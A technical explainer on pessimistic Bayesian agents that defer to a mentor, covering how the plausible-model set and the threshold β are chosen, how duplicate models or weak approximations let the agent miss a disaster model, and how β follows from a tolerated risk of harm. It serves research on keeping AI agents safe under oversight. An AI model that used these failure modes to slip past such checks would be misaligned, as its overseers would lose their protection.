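# Choosing the Plausible-Model Set and the Pessimism Parameter in Pessimistic Bayesian Agents

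## The pessimistic agent and the threshold that has to be set

A pessimistic Bayesian agent is a theoretical design for a machine that learns to act well in a world it does not fully know. It keeps many hypotheses about how the world works, weights them by the evidence, and picks the course of action that does best in the worst case among the hypotheses it counts as plausible. When even the best worst case is hopeless, it hands the decision to a mentor, which can be a human or a trusted program. Michael Cohen, then at the University of Oxford, and Marcus Hutter, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, defined the agent and proved its main properties in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They set out to make a learner that avoids failures its designers cannot describe in advance.

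The agent is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial which actions bring it reward. In a complicated world, its designers cannot list every bad outcome and forbid each one. A weak agent in a simple world could take only the actions it has seen the mentor take in the same situation, but in a complicated world the exact same situation almost never comes up twice. Cohen and Hutter therefore wanted the agent to be cautious about novelty in general. Its level of caution depends on a number between 0 and 1, written β, which someone has to choose.

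### World-models and their weights

At each timestep, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history, possibly with some randomness. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the whole history and the agent's action. Earlier work on avoiding unspecified failures nearly always assumed a world with finitely many states, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Cohen and Hutter make no such assumption. In their setting, the next observation may depend on something that happened ten thousand steps ago, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

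Before it has any data, the agent gives each world-model ν a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After the history $h_{<t}$, Bayes' rule turns these into posterior weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

A model's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to each observation and reward that arrived, rescaled so that all the models' weights sum to 1. A model that predicted badly loses weight to models that predicted well. Two models that have made identical predictions so far keep the ratio of their prior weights, however long the history is, even if their predictions differ completely for an action that nobody has tried.

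The theorems also assume realizability, which means that the true world, written μ, is one of the models on the agent's list. This ensures that, with probability 1, the true model's posterior weight never approaches zero. The assumption is weaker when the list is longer. Cohen and Hutter allow any countable collection, and their main example is all world-models that a computer program could approximate from below, which is so broad that the assumption is barely restrictive. A list short enough for a real computer to handle would probably leave out the true model, and then the guarantees would no longer apply.

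To compare policies the agent needs a score. The value of a policy π in a world-model ν is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\big]$$

Here E is the probability-weighted average over everything that may follow the history so far, when π chooses the actions and ν supplies the observations and rewards. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly the weight on future rewards shrinks. The factor 1 − γ in front keeps every value between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns a reward of 0.7 at every step has a value of 0.7.

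### The plausible set and the worst case

At each timestep, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to the plausible set, $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, from the highest down until their weights sum to more than β. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". The excluded models always have a combined weight below 1 − β, so any model with a weight of at least 1 − β is included. The 95% pessimistic agent therefore includes every hypothesis to which it assigns at least a 5% probability. Other rules for choosing the set exist, and they behave differently.

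The pessimistic value of a policy is the lowest value it gets in any model of the plausible set, and the agent's own policy is the one that makes this lowest value as high as possible:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

Suppose an agent looks after a garden and earns reward for healthy plants. For years it has watered and weeded by hand. Today it could spray a weedkiller that nobody has used there. Four world-models share all the posterior weight, and all four fit its observations from those years.

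| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the usual routine | Value of spraying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the weedkiller works | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B: it works but harms a few flowers | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| C: it poisons the soil | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| D: blight ends all reward today, whatever the agent does | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, gets about 0.67 for the routine and 0.76 for spraying, and sprays. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 also sprays, because its plausible set contains only A and B. At β = 0.9, model C joins the set. The worst case for spraying drops to 0.05 while the worst case for the routine stays at 0.68, so the agent keeps weeding by hand. At β = 0.97, model D also joins, and both options have a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer either and turns to the mentor.

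The agent avoids the weedkiller without being told that it can be dangerous. Years of data have ruled out the models that were wrong about watering, so the remaining models roughly agree about it and their worst case is close to their average. The agent has no data on the weedkiller, so one model that predicts a bad outcome can rule it out if that model has enough weight. In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen put it more loosely, saying that the agent plans for the worst case "within reason", meaning within the models that still predict its past observations fairly well. The formula comes from an earlier design by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which used the best case to encourage exploration. Taking the minimum over models instead of the maximum discourages exploration in general, so the agent with β = 0.9 refuses the weedkiller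 even if it is excellent.

### When the agent asks the mentor

An agent that avoids everything new would never learn which new things are safe, so in this design a mentor does the exploring. The mentor is a human or a trusted policy that chooses the action whenever the agent asks, and a timestep at which this happens is called a query. The mentor only has to avoid causing disasters when it acts, whereas other safety schemes rely on a human watching the agent to recognise when it is about to do harm and step in.

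The agent also keeps weights over mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following, and it updates them only from the timesteps at which the mentor chose the action. Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor's true policy is on this list as well. At every timestep the agent then decides whether to ask:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
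2. It computes X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It computes Y, the highest pessimistic value that any policy achieves.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and temporarily treats it as true, a technique called Thompson sampling that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The more the mentor might improve on the agent's cautious plan, the more likely a query becomes. In the garden with β = 0.9, Y is 0.68. Suppose the agent has put all its weight on a mentor-model that sprays. If it draws model A, X is 0.90, and it queries if Z is smaller than the gap X − Y = 0.22, which happens with probability 0.11. Drawing B leads to a query with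 probability 0.085, and drawing C or D never does. Averaged over the four models, the chance of a query today is about 9%.

If nothing else changes, the mentor will eventually get a turn and may spray. If the plants thrive, C and D lose most of their weight, spraying no longer has a terrible worst case, and the agent can then spray on its own. If the soil is poisoned, the agent learns that too, but the garden is damaged. The design therefore moves the risk of first attempts to the mentor without removing it.

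The rule that the agent must query when Y is zero is called the zero condition. It explains why the set-up requires the rewards the agent actually receives to stay above some small positive number. Over time, the models in the plausible set come to agree with the true world about the consequences of what the agent actually does, so the pessimistic value of its usual conduct approaches the true value. With a floor under the real rewards, that true value is positive, and after some point the zero condition cannot hold again. Without the floor, the agent might keep meeting the condition and querying forever. Zero reward remains possible in the agent's models, where it represents disaster, but it never actually occurs. Cohen had presented the design on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2020, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.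 In that post, michaelcohen (2020) adds that a lapse in the floor would break only the performance results and leave the safety result intact.

### What Cohen and Hutter proved

With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy in the true world is, in the limit, at least as high as that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of a query falls to zero. The theorem gives no rate for this fall. For any event within a chosen limit of computational complexity and any tolerated probability of failure δ, there is a β below 1 such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the event either never happens or is first caused by the mentor's action rather than the agent's.

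In this theorem, an event is any set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the actual history enters the set. The complexity limit means that a program with bounded time and memory could check whether the event has just happened. Designers need only an upper limit on how hard the event is to recognise, and a collection of world-models rich enough to contain programs that recognise it. They do not have to write such a program or know which event to fear. The forum post's example is the event that everyone is probably about to be dead. The guarantee covers actions that cause the event immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause it next year is a different event, which may be harder to compute and may fall outside the limit. The theorem does not distinguish good events from bad ones, so it applies to a first cure for a disease as much as to a first catastrophe.

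Raising β toward 1 does not necessarily turn a free agent into a copy of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether it would and found a counterexample. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so that the mentor averages 3/4. At every β, however close to 1, the agent ends up choosing heads clearly more than half the time. Both actions are familiar and the plausible models agree about them, so pessimism gives the agent no reason to avoid the better one.

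Nobody can run this agent with a rich collection of models. Cohen and Hutter's planning procedure goes through every possible future until discounting makes the rest negligible. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that point is 459 steps ahead, and even a toy world with two actions, one observation and two levels of reward has more than 10²⁷⁶ futures of that length. They say the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple, and that its use is to inspire approximations. Three years later, in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, a doctoral thesis about this agent and a related one that imitates, Cohen (2023) still said that both need more efficient ways of measuring uncertainty.

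### A number that the theorems do not supply

Even with unlimited computing power, a designer would have to choose a value for β, because it is part of the agent's definition. The two performance theorems give no reason to prefer 0.999999 to 0.9, because they describe what happens after unlimited time and hold for every β strictly between 0 and 1. The safety theorem gives a reason only to raise β. For each event and each δ, its guarantee holds for every β close enough to 1, and the harder the event is to describe, the higher β has to be.

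Setting the threshold to 1 would defeat the purpose. A rich collection always contains some model that fits the past perfectly and predicts zero reward from now on, like the blight in the garden. An agent that counted every such model would meet the zero condition at every timestep and always defer to the mentor. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter report that Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice for an older, simpler kind of worst-case learner.

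The agent becomes useful at some β below 1, and Cohen and Hutter offer an informal way to think about where. They suggest that how far a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform a human mentor depends on how often people fail to notice and exploit patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. Their hesitant answer is "very often". In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen again said he expected that such an agent could outperform humans, because the ordinary consequences of human actions already support many confident generalisations. This intuition is a reasonable argument that an agent with β = 0.99 can be competent, but it doesn't show that the agent would be safe. The safety theorem may well require a β with many more nines for the events that matter most, and the intuition weakens with each added nine, because far fewer of the patterns that people miss are 99.9999%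 certain.

A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself. In the 2020 forum post, michaelcohen expected, without having tried to prove it, that more pessimism also means a smaller chance of surpassing human performance. If β is high enough for confidence in the agent's safety, Cohen wrote, "it is not clear to me how useful the agent would be". The 2026 successor to the design replaces β with a different parameter but has the same trade-off. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave it to future experiments whether safety and performance can be balanced at a level fit for real tasks.

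## Choosing the rule that decides which models count as plausible

The meaning of a β value depends on the rule that uses it, and designs related to Cohen and Hutter's use other rules. Two rules applied to the same beliefs can produce different plausible sets and sometimes different actions.

### Three places to draw the line

Rank the world-models by posterior weight and write $w_n$ for the weight of the n-th. Cohen and Hutter's total-weight rule keeps the first k models, where k is the smallest number for which

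$$w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_k > \beta$$

Suppose five models have weights 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and β = 0.95. The first three weights add up to 0.90, which is below β, and the first four add up to 0.96, so the rule keeps the first four models.

The relative-weight rule compares each model with those ranked above it. It keeps the n-th model if

$$w_n \;\ge\; \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)$$

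where α is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more caution. With α = 0.1, the third model needs a weight of at least 0.09 and has 0.10, so it stays. The fourth needs 0.096 and has 0.06, so the rule keeps three models. Further down the ranking the weights shrink while the sum grows, so every model after the first failure fails too.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced this rule for a learner that imitates its mentor. The learner's list contains mentor-models instead of world-models. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible mentor-model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks the mentor with the remaining probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same relative-weight rule to theories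 of the world, to put an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm.

The fit rule starts from a loss, a number that is larger the worse a model predicted the history. It keeps every model whose loss is within a fixed margin m of the best:

$$L(\nu) \;\le\; \min_{\nu'} L(\nu') + m, \qquad L(\nu) = -\sum_{k<t} \ln \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k) + \text{a charge for complexity}$$

Cohen describes this rule in words in the post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, where the complexity charge is optional. If the charge is −ln w(ν), the negative logarithm of the prior weight, the rule keeps every model whose posterior weight is at least $e^{-m}$ times the largest. With m = 2.4, that factor is about 0.09, so the cutoff for the five-model list is 0.045 and four models stay.

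The fit rule without the charge predates the pessimistic agent. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) drop a model once the probability it gave to the history falls below z times the best model's probability, which is a margin of −ln z in log probability. Their agent then assumes the best case among the remaining models, and a dropped model never returns.

*ARMOR* (2022) gives a version of this rule for pessimistic agents in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It scores each model by the log-probability the model assigned to the recorded transitions, minus the model's squared errors in predicting reward, and keeps all models within a margin of the best score. It then judges a policy by its worst-case gain over a reference policy instead of its worst-case value. In the garden, every policy would have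 a gain of zero under the model in which blight ends all reward, so that model would no longer make all options look equally hopeless, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's agent at β = 0.97.

### How a duplicate can change the action

With the same five weights, the gardening agent might now consider a new fertiliser. The usual routine has a value of 0.60 in all five models. The fertiliser has values of 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10, so only the model with the lowest weight predicts a disaster. The total-weight rule with β = 0.95 leaves that model out. The fertiliser's worst case is then 0.70, which is above 0.60, so the agent uses the fertiliser.

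Suppose the list contains the fourth model twice, with a weight of 0.03 for each copy. The agent still gives that world a probability of 0.06, and an ordinary Bayesian average would not change. But the ranked weights are now 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The disaster model, with a weight of 0.04, has moved up to fourth place and is now included, and because the first four weights add up to only 0.94, the rule also adds a fifth model. The fertiliser's worst case drops to 0.10, so the agent keeps to its routine.

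The other rules respond differently. The table numbers the worlds 1 to 5 in their original order and shows which have at least one copy in the plausible set.

| Rule | Original list | World 4 split into two copies of 0.03 | World 3 split into two copies of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight, β = 0.95 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Relative weight, α = 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
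| Fit with prior charge, m = 2.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The relative-weight rule is unaffected by the split that makes the total-weight rule fail, but it fails in a worse way when world 3 is split into two copies. Each copy has too little weight to count as plausible, so the rule excludes both. If world 3 had been the one that predicted disaster, the agent would have become bolder because the same hypothesis was listed twice.

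Under the total-weight rule, the excluded models together weigh less than 1 − β, so a world whose copies add up to 1 − β or more always keeps at least one copy in the set. A lighter world can lose all its copies when it is split. For example, at β = 0.85 the rule keeps worlds 1, 2 and 3, but if world 3 is split, world 4 takes its place.

Duplicating a model does not affect the fit rule if the loss measures only fit, because identical copies have identical losses and don't change the loss of any other model. The same is true if the complexity penalty depends on the length of each program, since adding a redundant program doesn't change the original's penalty. The losses in the table come from splitting one prior weight equally between two copies, which adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the loss of each.

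Duplicates are hard to avoid when the models are computer programs, because adding an instruction that does nothing creates a second, longer program for the same world. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, each program has a prior weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length, so the original and all its padded variants each get a share of the prior. Cohen and Hutter avoid exact duplicates in theory because their collection is a set of world-models, which contains each one only once. But a computer would have to work with programs, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

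Even a small problem can contain duplicate theories. Bengio and colleagues test their method on a game with ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, where a hidden string of ten bits determines which features pay. If none of the ten options has a certain feature, two strings that differ only in that bit predict exactly the same rewards. Their theorem for independent, identically distributed data requires all theories to be distinct, because the ratio of two identical theories' weights never changes and so neither weight can approach 1. Their theorem for the relative-weight rule holds even with duplicates, but its guarantee covers one particular entry on the list of theories, and that entry has less prior weight if other entries describe the same world.

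Statisticians met the same problem when averaging over regression models. According to *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014), Edward George first noted in 1999 that redundant models get more prior weight than they should. If a dataset contains ten copies of one variable and every subset of variables is equally likely a priori, the prior probability that the model includes at least one copy is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes the usual remedy, a dilution prior, which gives a cluster of redundant models a reasonable total weight and divides it evenly among them.

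A dilution prior corrects the effect of duplicate models on the average, but not on the cutoff. In the fertiliser example, world 4's weight was exactly 0.06 before and after the split, as a dilution prior would ensure, but the action still changed. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) instead recommends stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction most accurate and is unaffected by duplicate models. However, stacking ignores prior weights, which are all that distinguish the true model from one that has predicted equally well so far but forecasts a disaster tomorrow.

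A more direct fix would be to group the copies and apply the cutoff to each group's total weight. That works for exact copies that someone can recognise. It is less clear how to treat two models that agree about the fertiliser but disagree about the weather next March. They describe different worlds but are effectively copies for today's decision, and a rich collection contains enormous numbers of such models. A designer would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as one, which adds a second threshold.

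### Which models are certain to be in the set

All three rules have a floor, a posterior weight at which a model is certain to be included regardless of the rest of the list. The floor is 1 − β for the total-weight rule, α for the relative-weight rule, and $e^{-m}$ for the fit rule with the prior charge. Much of the theory depends on these floors, because a safety proof has to show that a particular model, such as the true one, never leaves the set. The rules differ in which models below the floor they include.

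Under the total-weight rule, a model below the floor may be included or excluded, depending on the weights of all the others. In the example, the disaster model was first excluded and then included, although its weight stayed at 0.04. Under the relative-weight rule, a model's inclusion depends only on the weights of the models ranked at or above it. Suppose someone adds a million obscure models that equally share a tenth of the total weight. The original weights shrink to 0.45, 0.27, 0.09, 0.054 and 0.036. With β = 0.95, the total-weight rule must now keep all five original models and just over half a million of the obscure ones. The relative-weight rule keeps the same three models as before, because both sides of its inequality shrink by a tenth.

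The relative-weight rule also limits the set to at most 1/α models, so with α = 0.1 it never contains more than ten. This is because the n-th heaviest model has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the n heaviest, and it needs a share of at least α to stay in. The total-weight rule always gives a finite set when β is below 1, but the set's size has no fixed upper limit.

The relative-weight rule can miss a danger that is spread across many improbable models. Suppose one harmless model has a weight of 0.9, and a thousand other models, each with a weight of 0.0001, predict for different reasons that a certain action ends badly. The agent then assigns a 10% probability to the action ending badly. At β = 0.95, the total-weight rule has to include about half of the thousand, so the agent avoids the action. At α = 0.05, the relative-weight rule keeps only the harmless model, and the agent ignores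 the danger unless α is lowered to about 0.0001. This is a serious argument for the total-weight rule if the agent is meant to be cautious about unforeseen failures, since there are usually many ways for something to go wrong, each of them improbable.

A small enough α restores the protection. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true mentor-model stays in the plausible set at every timestep with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If a million models start out equally likely, α = 0.1 keeps only ten of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A useful guarantee would need an α far below one in a million. The proof uses only the floor, so the total-weight rule and the fit rule with the prior charge have the same guarantee, with 1 − β or $e^{-m}$ in place of α.

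Without a complexity penalty, the guarantee for the fit rule rests on a different argument. With probability at most z, a given wrong model will ever assign the history at least 1/z times the probability that the true model assigns it. With N models, Sunehag and Hutter's result therefore holds with probability at least 1 − z(N − 1). For 1,001 models and a 1% chance of failure, z has to be 0.00001. The bound gives no guarantee for an infinite list of models, so a rich collection needs the complexity penalty. Designers of offline methods also set such margins from the tolerated chance of failure. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the margin is wide enough to keep the true value function in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, so the lowest value in the set is a safe underestimate of the real one.

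### Why the total-weight rule works in the limit

The set chosen by total weight can be huge and can change at every timestep. One might fear that there is always some badly mistaken model passing through it. Cohen and Hutter rule this out with a result they call the Merging of Top Opinions lemma:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} d(\mu,\nu \mid h_{<t}) = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

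Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true model μ and the model ν assign to any single event in the whole future, if the agent keeps behaving as it does. By the lemma, even the worst predictor in the plausible set becomes accurate, for every β strictly between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps.

1. Each model's posterior weight settles down to some limit.
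2. Each model either merges with the truth, so that its distance d goes to zero, or has a posterior weight that goes to zero. This builds on work by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962, which Hutter later generalised.
3. The limits of all the posterior weights add up to 1. With infinitely many models this needs proof, because weight could in principle keep moving down the list forever, with each model fading while ever newer ones take over.
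4. Some finite group of models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight. After some time, a model outside the group is too light to enter the plausible set. Every model inside the group has a positive limit and so merges with the truth, and because the group is finite, the worst of them merges as well.

Cohen and Hutter introduce the third step, which they say they could not find in earlier work. Duplicates don't undermine any of this, because two copies of a world merge with the truth at the same time, so it makes no difference which of them is in the set.

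The lemma covers only the actions the agent takes. In the fertiliser example, all five models may agree about the usual routine, so if neither the agent nor the mentor ever uses the fertiliser, no observation will distinguish the models. An agent whose list contains the extra copy would then never use the fertiliser, while an agent with the same beliefs but no extra copy would have used it on the first day. Performance in the limit therefore doesn't justify ignoring duplicates.

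The relative-weight rule makes stronger proofs possible. Cohen and colleagues show that the weighted average of the top n models' predictions has a finite total squared error over all time, as does the average of the top n − 1. The two averages differ only by the n-th model, which has at least a share α of the larger average, so its total error must also be finite. There are at most 1/α such models, and adding up their errors gives an explicit bound, which limits how often the imitator asks its mentor. Under the total-weight rule, this argument fails because the last model in the set may have a tiny share of the average and can be badly wrong without affecting it much. The rule only partly explains the better result, because imitation is also an easier problem than reinforcement learning, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

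### Finding the set on a computer

To get exact posterior weights, the agent would have to divide by a sum over all its models, and with infinitely many models nobody can compute that sum exactly. Cohen and Hutter give a procedure that finds the total-weight set anyway. It goes through the models in order of prior weight and, after each one, does the following:

1. It multiplies the new model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the history, and adds this product to the sum for all models checked so far.
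2. It adds up the prior weights of all the unchecked models. Their products cannot exceed this number, because no model gives the history a probability above 1.
3. It ranks the checked models and adds them to a candidate set from the top, stopping at any model whose product is smaller than the prior weight of the next unchecked model, since that one might outrank it.
4. It accepts the candidate set if the set exceeds β even when every unchecked model fits perfectly, and if the last model added is needed even when every unchecked model fits not at all. Otherwise it checks another model.

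When the running total falls very close to β, the procedure has to check many more models before it can stop. Long histories are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the world is noisy, and no checked model gave more than a probability of 1/2 to any of 100 observations. The products then add up to less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With β = 0.95, the procedure cannot stop until the total prior weight of the unchecked models is below about 4 × 10⁻³², which makes the search infeasible for any rich collection of models.

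The relative-weight rule requires somewhat less, because the unknown sum cancels out of its inequality. Let c be the prior weight of the next unchecked model. The search can stop once c is below α times the sum of those products found so far that are at least c, because every other model, checked or not, is then too light to keep. This condition involves the prior weight of one unchecked model instead of the whole remaining tail, but the threshold is of a similar size. Bengio and colleagues expect practical systems to estimate the posterior with neural networks or random sampling, and they warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. For example, a sampler that draws models in proportion to their weight will find a model of weight 0.001 about once in a thousand draws, and the dangerous models that pessimism is meant to catch may be far lighter.

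They also prove a bound that needs no cutoff. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior weight of the truth. This bound is easier to approximate, but the division can make it useless. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.001 on the truth, a theory with a posterior weight of 0.01 that is certain of harm gives an upper limit of 200 on a probability.

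The fit rule doesn't require a list of plausible models. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes training an adversary, which is a world-model, to match the recorded observations and rewards while predicting low rewards for the agent. The margin m limits how much accuracy the adversary may give up to predict lower rewards, so a wider margin makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent practises inside this model, acts in the real world, and collects new data on which the adversary trains again. In effect, the adversary's training searches for the worst-case model in the plausible set. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning already use this approach. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a class of methods as a game between a worst-case model and a policy, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*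 (2025) lists the approach among the standard forms of pessimism.

This is the only one of the three rules with an obvious route to large neural networks, but its guarantees do not automatically hold for them. If training fails to find the worst model within the margin, the agent overestimates its worst-case value, and nothing in the procedure reveals the error. Approximation can also fail where accuracy matters most. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that, for agents without a plausible set, a predictor's errors can concentrate on worlds with little prior weight and on actions that are rare in the training data.

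The margin also becomes harder to interpret. The theory needs a margin on the total loss, where a difference of 2.4 already means that a model is eleven times less probable than the best one. Engineers usually track the average loss per observation. Over a million observations, an average margin of 0.001 adds up to 1,000, which admits models $e^{1000}$ times less probable than the best. If a network's average loss varies by 0.001 between training runs, a designer could not enforce a much stricter margin. The agent would still be pessimistic with such a loose margin, but the designer could no longer interpret the margin in terms of probability.

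## Computing the threshold from a tolerated risk of harm

A designer who can say how much risk is acceptable can work backwards to a value of β that is high enough. The tool for this is a theorem that Cohen and Hutter call Probably Respecting Precedent, where the precedent is that some event E has never happened. For every event that a program can recognise within the chosen limits on time and memory, they prove that

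$$\Pr[\text{the agent's own action is ever the first to cause } E] \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long that is. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model, and c_E shrinks as E gets harder to describe. The proof is short and shows where both terms come from.

### A model that predicts doom

Cohen and Hutter construct a world-model $\mu_E$, the doom model of E, which is the same as the true model except that the reward is zero forever once E happens. The number c_E is the prior weight of the doom model divided by the prior weight of the true model.

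In the garden, let E be the first use of the weedkiller. The doom model and the true model agree about every day before anyone sprays, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then:

$$w(\mu_E \mid h_{<t}) = c_E\,w(\mu \mid h_{<t}) \quad\text{as long as } E \text{ has not happened}$$

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the doom model with 0.01, so c_E is 0.1. If ten years of gardening raise the true model's weight to 0.6, the doom model's weight rises to 0.06. Watering and weeding cannot reduce the agent's suspicion of the weedkiller relative to its confidence in the true model.

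The total-weight rule includes every model that weighs more than 1 − β. While the doom model is in the plausible set, any policy that causes E with its next action has a pessimistic value of exactly zero, because the zero rewards begin with that action. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it and does not cause E. If no policy has a positive pessimistic value, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses. This happens, for example, when E is the arrival of timestep 1,000, which every action causes. In both cases, the agent's own action is not the first to cause E.

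### How far the true model can fall

The agent can fail only if the doom model's weight drops to 1 − β or below, which means that the true model's weight has dropped to (1 − β)/c_E or below. The true model can lose weight when a wrong model happens to predict better for a while. The rest of the proof bounds the probability that the true model's weight drops this low.

It helps to look at the inverse of the true model's weight. Suppose an agent predicting a fair coin gives weight 1/2 to the true model and 1/2 to a model that always predicts heads. The inverse is then 2. If the coin lands heads, the true model's weight falls to 1/3 and the inverse rises to 3. If it lands tails, the wrong model is ruled out, so the true model's weight rises to 1 and the inverse falls to 1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the inverse after the toss averages 2, the same as before it.

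In general, when the true model generates the observations, the expected inverse weight after the next step is never higher than the current inverse weight, whatever actions the agent chooses. By Joseph Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is therefore at most 1/k. Cohen and Hutter explain this with a bet, as do Bengio and colleagues. Suppose you buy a share whose price never rises on average, and you sell it only if the price reaches k times what you paid. If the chance of that were greater than 1/k, you would make a profit on average, which is impossible.

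With k = 1/δ, the inequality means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight always stays above δ times its prior weight. In the garden, there is at least a 95% chance that the true model's weight never falls to 0.005. In that case, the doom model's weight never falls to 0.0005 before someone sprays, so β = 0.9995 keeps the risk at 5% or less. Setting k to c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

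Without further assumptions, we can't tighten the bound on the probability that the true theory loses a given share of its weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories and a first observation that is either 0 or 1. The first observation is 1 with probability δ, say 1%, under the true theory and with probability 1 under the rival. Every later observation is a fair coin flip under both theories. There is a 1% chance that the first observation is 1, and if the true theory's prior weight is small, its weight then drops to about 1% of the prior. It never recovers, because later observations are equally likely under both theories.

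### From the bound to a value of β

To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the designer needs

$$1-\beta \;\le\; \delta\,c_E\,w(\mu)$$

The product c_E·w(μ) is the prior weight of the doom model, the hypothesis that the world is exactly as it is except that E ends all reward. The designer can therefore ignore at most a fraction δ of that weight. The same method works for the other two cutoff rules, with their floors α and $e^{-m}$ in place of 1 − β.

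For a rich collection of models, β must be extremely close to 1. If the tolerated risk is 1%, the true model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the event has c_E = 2⁻²⁰, then the doom model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹²⁰, or about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁷. So 1 − β can be at most about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹, which means β starts with 38 nines. This β rounds to 1 in 64-bit floating point, so a program would have to store 1 − β instead.

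The powers of two come from priors based on program length, which Ebtekar and Cohen also use. A description of the doom model can consist of the true model's description, a routine that checks for E, and a little fixed code to connect them. Each extra bit in the routine halves c_E and so halves the permitted 1 − β.

| Extra bits needed to describe the doom model | Largest 1 − β for δ = 1% and w(μ) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
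|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| 20 | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 21 | 3.8 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 100 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶³ |
| 1,000 | 7.4 × 10⁻³³⁴ |

The tolerated risk affects β much less than the complexity does. Lowering the risk from 1% to one in a million adds four nines to β, about as many as 13 extra bits of description. Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, and a thousand bits is 125 characters, so most events that people worry about probably belong near the bottom of the table or below it. Only the extra length counts, which may help because the routine can reuse parts of the true model. If the true model's program already keeps track of people, a check on whether they are alive might need little new code.

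### What a lower threshold might still achieve

At β = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 divided by the prior weight of the doom model. If that weight is 0.01 or less, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. With the weights in the example, the bound is about 10³⁴. A 99% pessimistic agent cannot get a 99% guarantee from this theorem, because the doom model would need all of the prior weight.

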